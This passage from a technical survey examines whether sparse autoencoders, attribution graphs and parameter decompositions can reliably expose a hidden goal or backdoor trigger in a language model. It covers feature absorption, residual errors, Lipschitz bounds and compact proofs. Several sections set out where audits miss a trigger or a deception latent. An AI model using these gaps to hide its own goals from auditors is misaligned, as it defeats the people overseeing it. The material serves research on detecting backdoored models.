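Researchers can train a dictionary twice on a real model and compare the results, since they have no list of the model's true components to check against. If the two runs find different latents, at most one can have found the model's own components. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement. It cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data, from different random starting values, learned different latents.

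Song and colleagues argue that top-k SAEs learn similar directions when retrained, but Nelson and colleagues point out that similar directions don't guarantee that the same latents fire on the same inputs. They prove that for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents. For example, if a dictionary contains the same direction twice, an encoder can use either copy without changing the reconstruction. An auditor who watches only one copy would miss the cases in which the other fires instead.

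Nelson and colleagues also propose a remedy. They allow negative strengths, so that the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for a direction and its opposite, and they encourage latents that fire together to have distinct directions. They report better stability and lower reconstruction error than with standard top-k SAEs. Their proof of near-uniqueness needs the distinctness condition only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. This makes the condition practical to measure, but it also limits the guarantee to inputs like those in the data, which may not include a rare trigger.

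The latents a dictionary finds also depend on how many it has. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, for example, a single San Francisco latent split into several as the number of latents grew. This splitting loses no information if the auditor reads all the labels. But even if every run found the same latents, they could still be wrong, since every run minimises the same objective and can produce the same error.

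### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption, in which a "dog" latent does not activate on labradors, is a mistake of this kind, and it can occur even when the reconstruction leaves no residual. Suppose a model has one component for deception and another for deception about test results. Let their directions $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The second component is active only when the first is, so the activation is $p$ for ordinary deception and $p + q$ for deception about test results.

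A dictionary with latents along $p$ and $q$ reconstructs both cases exactly, and so does one with latents along $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$. To represent deception about test results, the first dictionary needs two latents with a total strength of 2, while the second needs one latent at strength 1.41. Both an L1 penalty and a tight top-k limit therefore favour the second dictionary. Its "deception" latent fires on ordinary deception but not when the model deceives someone about test results. The latent that fires instead may well get the label "test results", since the texts that activate it all involve test results.

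Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs for real language models. According to Bal's summary of their work, changing the dictionary's size or sparsity doesn't remove it. The uniqueness theorems don't rule it out either, because $q$ never occurs without $p$, so the data lack the variety the theorems require. Safety concepts are likely to have this problem, since broad ones such as deception or harm have many special cases. If a broad latent is inactive, an auditor has to check the narrower latents that may have absorbed the concept before drawing any conclusion.

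### How much a label proves

Researchers usually score labels automatically. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model read up to 15 of the texts that activated a latent most strongly and wrote a description. A second language model then read 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and used the description to guess which ones did. For a trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B, these guesses were right 90% of the time.

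If a latent fires rarely, a label that scores 90% on a test split evenly between active and inactive texts can still be wrong about most of the texts it picks out. Suppose one text in 1,000 activates the latent, and the label is wrong for 10% of the texts that activate it and 10% of those that don't. Among a million texts, the label correctly picks out 900 and wrongly picks out 99,900, so fewer than 1% of its picks are right. An auditor should also examine the 10% of active texts that the label fails to predict, because a second, less innocent meaning would be found there.

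An SAE can score well even with nearly random directions, as the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues mentioned earlier showed. In some of their SAEs the directions stayed fixed at random values. In others the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The BatchTopK versions compare as follows:

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random | Fixed at random |
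|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The labels of the SAE kept near random scored 0.88, while those of the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful components.

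The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In the paper's significance tests across models and designs, trained SAEs beat the baselines on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, and on the other two measures in 21 and 20 of 30. The directions kept near random could also move further than that name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that is far closer than chance, so those latents could still have learned much about the model's components. The directions fixed at random are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

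Random directions detected single concepts almost as well as learned ones, probably because with 73,728 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Defenders can also reply that tests of single latents are unfair because an SAE represents concepts through groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the detection test with five latents per concept, and the best baselines came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAEs. If SAEs do represent concepts through groups, reading labels one at a time is the wrong way for an auditor to search for a hidden goal, and nobody has a list of the groups.

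### Latents that match a component and never fire

A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still be useless as a detector, because the decoder sets its direction while the encoder decides when it fires. Bal checked this in the toy model by presenting each component alone and recording whether the matching latent fired. In the best SAE, all 22 components had a matching latent, but two of these latents never fired in 500 trials, despite cosines above 0.999. In the SAE with 13 active latents, three of 18 never fired. (Bal's abstract gives a figure of 77% for an earlier run, but only one of the 17 silent latents behind it met his own standard for a match.)

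The silent latents arise because the toy model stores some pairs of components in opposite directions. One latent along that line matches both components if the comparison ignores sign, but it can fire only for the one it points toward. Setting the latent to a negative value still produces the other component's effect, so an experiment that edits the model through this latent could succeed even though a monitor that checks whether the latent fires would miss that component.

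Bal compared each component only with its closest latent, so another latent pointing the right way may have fired instead. His results show that a latent can closely match a component's direction without reliably detecting it, but not that the dictionary lost the component. His check on a published GPT-2 SAE is also small. Using a looser standard, he found matches for seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might respond to several unrelated things, or his estimates of the concepts' directions might be poor.

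### What a reading tool can prove absent

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes the general structure of the examples so far. A tool reads a model's representation and produces an output. If the outputs for two inputs differ, the representations must differ too, so the model distinguishes the inputs. If the outputs match, either the representations are the same or the tool has given two different ones the same output. Matching outputs therefore prove that a distinction is absent only where the tool gives every representation a different output. Nothing computed later from the tool's output can recover a distinction that the tool has lost.

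The first of two steps in a dictionary audit turns an activation into latent strengths. If the residual is always zero, the strengths determine the activation, so two inputs with identical strengths have identical activations, and the model does not distinguish between them at that layer and token. If the residual can have length up to $\varepsilon$, two activations with identical strengths can differ by up to $2\varepsilon$.

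A perfect reconstruction therefore gives a real guarantee, but the coordinate axes and the raw activation give the same one. The guarantee is also rarely useful. A language model's activations nearly always differ a little between two texts, if only because the words differ. The auditor wants to know whether those differences include a particular one, such as recognition of a trigger. Mahran also notes that a model can draw a distinction without being able to act on it, so finding a difference doesn't establish that a backdoor exists.

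The second tool turns strengths into labels, and this step gives many different activations the same description even when the residual is zero. In the toy example, a French recipe at strengths 1 and 1 and the trigger at strengths 0.6 and 0.8 both produce the list "French, cooking". The model can respond differently to the two because their strengths differ, but someone reading the list can't distinguish them. Printing the strengths beside the labels would show that the two differ, but not what the difference means. More distinctions are lost when several latents share a label or when a label covers only a latent's most common meaning.

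Researchers can measure this loss when they have planted a trigger themselves, by running the model on pairs of texts with and without the trigger and comparing the two lists of labels. If the model's behaviour changes but the lists stay the same, the labels have merged two cases that the model treats differently. An auditor relying on the labels would then miss the trigger, however small the residual was.

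## Can a decomposition be built that leaves nothing out?

Researchers can make any decomposition exact by adding whatever it misses as one more term. An auditor then has to determine how much that term affects the model's behavior and whether anyone can interpret it. Circuit tracing includes this term in its causal graph as an unlabeled node. Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations, and it also leaves a remainder. Weight-sparse training produces a different model, with so few connections that people may be able to read it without a dictionary.

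### The residual as a node in a graph

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model. They rewrote the model as a graph whose nodes are the latents' strengths and the SAEs' residuals. Because each activation equals its reconstruction plus its residual, the rewriting leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

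To find the nodes behind a behaviour, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = a') - m(x),$$

where $x$ is the first prompt and $a'$ is the node's value on the second. Running the model again for every node would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients, in the simplest case as $\nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$. The calculation works for a residual as well as for a latent. An error node, which holds a residual, therefore gets a measured effect even though it has no label.

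The reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the activations' variance. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance at choosing singular or plural verbs, whereas a graph of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could do. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The errors weren't enough to do the task on their own, though, since removing a few important latents eliminated the model's performance even when every error node was kept.

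### How circuit tracing scores its errors

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They first tested a replacement model, in which these reconstructions replace every MLP output. On prompts where an 18-layer research model was right but less than 80% confident, a replacement with 10 million latents chose the same next token 50% of the time.

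To match the original model's outputs exactly, they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It copies the original's normalisation factors and the attention patterns that determine how much each token draws on the others. It also adds error nodes equal to the true MLP outputs minus the reconstructions. A transcoder with no latents would also give an exact match, because its error nodes would contain the entire MLP outputs.

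Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the graph's influence comes from errors. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes, because only tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges. The completeness score is more lenient because it measures influence one step at a time. It is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

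Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error node, and the latent gets 70% from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The completeness score is the weighted average of 0.9 for the output (weight 1) and 0.7 for the latent (weight 0.9), or about 0.81.

One of the published graphs has similar scores, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, so about 39% of its influence starts at errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same prompt scores 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. Replacement is probably lower because the paths are longer and errors can enter at every step. In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Because the scores use absolute values, the 39% doesn't measure how much the output would change without the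 errors.

### How often the graphs are usable

Both scores measure only the influence represented in the graph, which doesn't explain how the attention patterns were computed. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. They found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

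By default, the graphs also omit inactive latents, although a response may depend on the model having suppressed one. In Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer. An auditor could miss this kind of suppression even when the replacement score is 1.

People usually look at a pruned graph, which leaves out still more. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by about 20%. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores.

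In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million latents to build attribution graphs for Haiku. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Their published examples are successes, and they caution that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a failure that is especially relevant to an audit. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder performs worse on text this unusual, and a hidden trigger might be equally unusual. The error nodes did at least make the failure visible, and the open-source library *circuit-tracer* also includes them in its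 graphs.

### Fragility near the activation threshold

An error node records the residual on one unedited prompt, but the true residual changes when a researcher edits the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters for top-k SAEs on small Pythia models. An edit at one layer can push latents at the next layer across the cutoff, just as a paraphrase can, but an ordinary attribution graph is computed as if the same latents stay active.

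Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents with quite different directions have scores of 1.00 and 0.98. An edit at the previous layer lowers the first score by 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged. The second latent now scores higher, so its strength jumps from zero to 0.98 and the first latent's strength falls to zero. The graph predicts that the first latent's strength will fall only to 0.95. If the activation has barely changed, the residual must have changed by nearly as much as the reconstruction, in the opposite direction.

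On five public pairs of SAEs, setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths. For the pair Li studied most closely, the ordinary graph's predictions had a median error of 0.74, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Adding the predicted changes to every latent's score and choosing the top $k$ again reduced the error to 0.12.

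Although the corrected graph predicted the latents better, it was worse at predicting the model's output. Li wrote the predicted strengths back into the model, kept the old residual, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 for the corrected graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switch on or off produce a larger change than the activation undergoes. In the real model, the residual also changes and cancels the excess, but a fixed error node can't. A list of the latents that an edit switched on or off may therefore partly reflect the dictionary's cutoff rather than the model.

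The error depends heavily on the activation rule. With a plain ReLU, strengths rise from zero without a jump, and the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which jumps at a threshold, but Li's experiments did not include those transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues separately compared the effects of edits to the local replacement model and to the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

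### Splitting the weights

A model's weights are the same on every input, so parts that sum to the weights leave no residual that varies from token to token. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a way to find such parts because an earlier method took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

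$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each part $u_c v_c^{\top}$ reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is defined as the matrix minus the sum of its parts, so the parts and $\Delta$ always add up to exactly the original matrix.

A separate network learns to give each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on every token. To test these values, training multiplies each part by a mask between $g_c$ and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays intact and a part with importance 0 may shrink or vanish. The remainder always has importance 0. Training penalises any change the masks cause in the model's outputs. It also penalises high importances, parts that matter on many tokens, and a large remainder.

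The masks should be harmless in every combination, because the effects of different parts can cancel out. Suppose one part makes a refusal more likely and another makes it less likely by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so both must count as important. Testing only their joint removal would miss this. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random masks along with masks chosen by gradient search to do as much damage as possible.

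### What exact summation guarantees

With all the parts intact and the remainder included, the decomposed model is identical to the original on every input, including untested ones. Error nodes can't guarantee this, because each one applies to a single prompt. If the decomposed matrices contain a backdoor, the parts and the remainder together must contain it too.

However, the parts and $\Delta$ can sum exactly to $W$ without explaining anything about the model, for example if every part is zero and $\Delta = W$. Like a perfect reconstruction, an exact sum also doesn't make the labels correct. A better test is to run the model using only the parts that the method rates as important.

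Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding table, which contains more than half of them. Of the 38,912 parts, about 10,000 were in use, and about 205 had an importance above zero on an average token. The last column below gives the share of the original's training compute at which it had reached the same loss:

| Weights used | Loss | Training compute |
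|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The full set of parts nearly reproduces the model, but the short list for each token, which an auditor would want to read, loses much of the model's ability. The short list's 12% is close to the 10% for the SAE spliced into GPT-4, but the comparison is loose because the SAE replaced one layer of a much larger model, while the parts replace almost every layer's weights.

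The importance values also fail under a long search for harmful masks. The divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. By the usual definition of divergence, a uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore ruin the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but an auditor still can't treat a low importance value as proof that a part is irrelevant.

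The method lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each used its standard training objective. It had no clear advantage when both used the same objective, although the transcoders overfitted more to whichever objective they were trained on.

Applications to larger models are at an early stage. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model and tried the earlier method on GPT-2 small. The post announcing the 2026 work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The masking results suggest that a larger decomposition would still need much better importance values before an auditor could rely on its short lists.

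### Models with few connections

Barez and colleagues include weight-sparse training among the methods for making models interpretable by design. This training forces most of a model's weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. If a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs kept one weight in 1,000, each output would depend on one input on average. A researcher could then follow a computation by listing its connections. This analysis uses the model's own neurons instead of latents, so it has no reconstruction step that could leave a residual.

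A sparse model performs worse than a dense model of the same size because it is less able to use the same neurons for many rare components. OpenAI researchers trained small transformers with sparse weights in 2025 and found that sparser weights made the circuits easier to read but the models less capable.

Interpreting a readable sparse model explains only that model. To audit an existing dense model with it, an auditor would have to translate between the two models' activations, and the translation would leave its own residual. Deploying the sparse model instead would avoid this problem but reduce performance. Auditors could also mislabel its neurons, just as they can mislabel latents.

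### Finding a trigger that no test activates

The three methods leave different things uninterpreted:

| Method | What sums exactly | What remains uninterpreted | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | Latents and error nodes sum to each MLP output, on one prompt | Error nodes, attention patterns and pruned nodes | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Parameter decomposition | Parts and remainder sum to each decomposed weight matrix | The remainder, the embedding table and parts without reliable labels | A transformer with 67 million parameters |
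| Weight-sparse training | Nothing needs summing, because the model is its own description | Neurons and connections without reliable labels | Small research transformers |

If a model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the auditor's texts, an attribution graph for one of those texts may show no sign of the backdoor, even in the graph's error nodes, because the mechanism isn't running. The weights contain the mechanism whether or not it runs, so an auditor who examines them has a chance of finding it.

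The backdoor would be hard to recognise among the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million, and about 29,000 parts fell below that level. A part that mattered only on the trigger would be among them. The penalty on the remainder depends only on the weights, so it somewhat favours moving the backdoor into the parts even if no text activates it. But without such text, little in training favours keeping the backdoor separate from unrelated mechanisms. In a weight-sparse model, the auditor would have fewer connections to inspect but would still have to work out what they do without seeing them used.

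## Does a small residual guarantee a small effect on behaviour?

A small residual guarantees a small effect on a model's outputs only if the later layers can't amplify small differences into large ones. Researchers can calculate the maximum amplification exactly for the last layer of some networks, but the bounds they can prove for the many layers of a transformer are usually too loose to be useful. Most of what is known about the effects of real residuals therefore comes from experiments.

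### From the residual to the output

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect three errors. Let $g$ be everything the model does after the layer that the dictionary describes. The original model then outputs $g(x)$, and the spliced model outputs $g(\hat{x})$. Let $\eta$ be any function that tries to predict the original output from the latent strengths $z$ alone. With averages taken over inputs, the errors are

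$$\mathrm{RE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g(x)-g(\hat{x})\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MCE} = \inf_{\eta}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g(x)-\eta(z)\|^2}.$$

RE is the typical length of the residual, FE is the error of the spliced model, and MCE is the lowest error that any predictor can approach using only the latents. Suppose also that $g$ never stretches the distance between two activations by more than a factor $L$, called its Lipschitz constant. Then

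$$\mathrm{MCE} \;\le\; \mathrm{FE} \;\le\; L \cdot \mathrm{RE}.$$

The left inequality holds because the spliced model is a predictor that uses only the latents, and the best such predictor can't do worse. The spliced model rebuilds the activation from the latents' strengths and runs the remaining layers on the result.

For any one input, the activation and its reconstruction are $\|e\|$ apart, so the outputs they produce are at most $L\|e\|$ apart. Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives the right-hand inequality. If the residual is always zero, FE and MCE are zero too, whatever $L$ is.

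If the activations are scaled to have a total variance of 1 and a dictionary leaves 10% of it unexplained, the typical residual has length $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. With an illustrative $L$ of 10, the output can change by up to 3.2. If the outputs are logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities, one token's score could rise by 2.2 while another's falls by 2.2. That would multiply the odds of the first token relative to the second by about 87, enough to turn a confident refusal into compliance. To limit the change to 0.1, the dictionary would have to leave only 0.01% of the variance unexplained.

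Like a perfect reconstruction, a small MCE doesn't show that a person can interpret the latents, since $\eta$ can be any function at all.

### An average is not a limit for each input

The chain uses root mean squares, which can be small even when the error on a rare input is large. In the example, the residual could be zero except on one input in 10,000, where its length would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 10{,}000} \approx 32$ and the output could change by about 320. An average squared residual of 0.1 implies only that at most a fraction $0.1/r^2$ of inputs have a residual longer than $r$.

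A guarantee for each input requires a bound on that input's own residual. If $\|e\| \le \varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $L\varepsilon$. This bound is of little use for an input the auditor already has, because running the original and spliced models gives the exact change. To cover unseen inputs, someone would have to prove that the residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$, which a finite sample can't do by itself.

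The effect on a transformer's output can be larger because later layers combine information from many tokens. If the splice replaces the activations of all 1,000 tokens in a text, and each residual has length 0.32, the combined residual has length $0.32 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 10$. With $L = 10$ for the whole text, the output could change by up to about 100, compared with 3.2 if only one token's activation were replaced.

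### How loose the bound is when L is known

Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on ResNet-50, an image classifier, at two places where the rest of the network is a linear map plus an offset, so $L$ can be calculated directly from the weights. They fitted SAEs and four other kinds of dictionary, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts, and measured the errors on held-out images.

The bound always held, but the actual error was 25% to 27% of it just before the final layer and 9% to 11% at the earlier place. These ratios were almost the same for all five kinds of dictionary. The bound was loose because most residuals pointed in directions that have little effect on the classifier's output, whereas $L$ is set by the direction with the largest effect. At the earlier place, errors from different parts of the image also partly cancelled.

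Lowering $L$ requires some knowledge of the residual's direction, because a residual that always pointed in the most sensitive direction would reach the bound. An auditor could measure the directions on a sample of inputs, but the result wouldn't apply to an input that produces a different kind of residual.

The bounds became much looser once a nonlinear step was involved. Kůr and colleagues also bounded the error from adding up each concept's separate contribution to the output. With linear decoders, the contributions summed exactly to the spliced model's output, but with a one-hidden-layer decoder, the bound was roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error. The bound also wasn't fully proved, because they had estimated one of its constants by sampling.

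### Worst-case amplification in a transformer

An upper bound on $L$ for a deep network is usually found by multiplying the bounds for its layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so if a layer's output can stretch a difference by a factor of $K$, the difference in the residual stream can grow by a factor of $1 + K$. With 20 remaining layers, the product is $2^{20}$, or about a million, if $K = 1$, but only 6.7 if $K = 0.1$, so it is very sensitive to uncertainty about each layer. The product is a valid bound but a conservative one, because it assumes that every layer receives the difference in the direction it stretches most.

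Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant $K$ when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. To see why, suppose that a token divides its attention equally between two others. Each of these has a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is what it passes on. In one dimension, suppose that the key and value are both $R$ for one token and both $-R$ for the other. A small change $\delta$ in the first token's query then changes the output by about $R^2\delta$, so doubling the size of the activations quadruples the sensitivity. Transformers normalise activations before attention, which keeps $R$ finite, but the resulting $K$ can still be very large.

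Auditors can easily find a lower bound on $L$ by perturbing an activation and measuring how far the output moves, and they can use gradients to search for worse perturbations. But this search can't rule out a worse one, however long it runs. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that calculating $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network.

Automated verifiers therefore calculate upper limits. They track a range for every number in the network and replace each nonlinear step with simpler functions that enclose it. The ranges widen from layer to layer. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and co-authors used this approach to verify sentiment classifiers with up to three transformer layers while one or two words of the input varied. Verifiers have improved since, but proving a useful $L$ for a language model with dozens of layers still seems far off.

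### Do real residuals do unusual damage?

If nobody can prove a useful limit, researchers can still measure whether real residuals tend to point in harmful directions. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small with two million tokens. He replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. He measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ.

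For the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The whole distribution across tokens shifted, so the gap wasn't caused by a few extreme tokens. When Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, the gap stayed above a factor of two in nearly every case, so it didn't depend on errors accumulating across the text. The gap varied a lot between tokens, but he found no link between its size and how common a token was.

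Readers of Gurnee's post suggested that random points were the wrong comparison. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given direction. A random error of length 1 therefore changes a later layer's input along that direction by about 0.04, while an error pointing along it changes the input by 1. An SAE that has learned directions the model uses will tend to make errors along such directions too. The greater damage from SAE errors might then be a sign that the SAE is working properly.

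Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with better baselines. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the researchers used the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones, scaled to the length of the residual. They avoided an earlier baseline that moved each activation towards another one, because this partly subtracts the original activation, which by itself seems to change the predictions more.

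Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for random directions. But the new baselines generally produced about as much divergence as the SAE reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same for SAEs with various numbers of active latents. They concluded that SAE errors are not abnormally harmful compared with these baselines. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which is a little too strong, since Lee and Heimersheim found considerable differences between layers that they couldn't explain.

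The dispute matters less to an auditor than it may seem. A residual isn't harmless if it does as much damage as an equally long difference between two real activations, because such differences carry what distinguishes one text from another. Both experiments also measured only average damage on one small model, so neither shows how much damage a residual could do on a rare input.

Lee and Heimersheim found that the change in predictions isn't proportional to the residual's length either. As they extended the residuals, the predictions usually changed little at first and then changed faster. This pattern was especially clear for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. Their residuals are generally long, but the predictions hardly changed until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, and then they diverged steeply. For comparison,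 the average distance between two activations at that layer was about 82. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the steep part of the curve even if typical residuals stay on the flat part.

### Later evidence on size and effect

A low fraction of variance unexplained can accompany a long and damaging residual. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, an independent researcher's log from February 2026, gives an example from two small Pythia models, with eight active latents per token. In the middle layers, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports:

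| Model | Variance explained | Typical residual length | Rise in loss after splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81% | 6.6 | 66% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 12.7 | 76% |

The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so its dictionary explained a greater share of the variance even though its residual was nearly twice as long. The Lipschitz bound depends on the residual's length, not on the share of variance explained.

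These SAEs had little training, and the uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlapped. When the researcher trained SAEs with 32 active latents on ten times as much text, the increase in loss shrank from 27% to 10% for the smaller model and from 29% to 8% for the larger. The log is therefore weak evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes experiments on how residuals affect Gemma 2 2B's ability to match verbs to their subjects. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuit for this task destroyed its performance, as it had in the smaller model that Marks and colleagues studied. But restoring a narrow group of SAE latents in the later middle layers completely repaired it. The missing information apparently affects the output through latents that an auditor could inspect. It may be an intermediate result that the model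 spreads across several layers, although the researchers couldn't test this explanation. The repair worked on one grammatical task, and it required knowing the latents' values in the original model.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can use an explanation of how a network works instead of multiplying worst-case limits for an unexplained network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 models, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, which had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

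Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to check far fewer cases. For whatever the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the worst case for accuracy. They call this pessimal ablation.

Their explanation is that the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next lower one, then copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can check simplified sequences and assume the worst order. The average results were:

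| Proof | Accuracy proved | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its three paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses under five percentage points. The shortest proof loses much more, because the explanation doesn't fully match what the models do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this trade-off as a general test of explanations, in which a good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight.

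The proved lower limit of 95.3% accuracy is compatible with wrong answers on nearly 790,000 inputs, and a backdoor could need only one. However, the proof covers every possible input, including those that no test sample contains. Gross and colleagues' method could in principle bound any property that someone can specify formally, such as "outputs the largest number", but nobody has a comparable definition of "has no hidden goal".

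### How small errors ruin a proof

In these models, the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives has one dominant pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next. The residual, made up of all the other patterns, accounts for less than 0.01% of the matrix's squared size. By the standards of a sparse dictionary, the dominant pattern alone would be an almost perfect reconstruction.

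The leftover patterns still matter in a worst-case calculation. The dominant pattern gives each number an attention score about 1.2 higher than that of the next lower number. The largest leftover pattern has a strength of about 13, which guarantees only that it shifts the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 13/\sqrt{32} \approx 3.2$. (The model divides the scores by $\sqrt{32}$.) In the worst case, this could reverse the order of neighbouring numbers. Gross and colleagues proved an average accuracy of 67.5% when they kept only the dominant pattern and bounded the rest carefully, but 28.4% when they relied on the strengths of the patterns alone. Treating another part of the model this way reduced the proved accuracy to about 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve.

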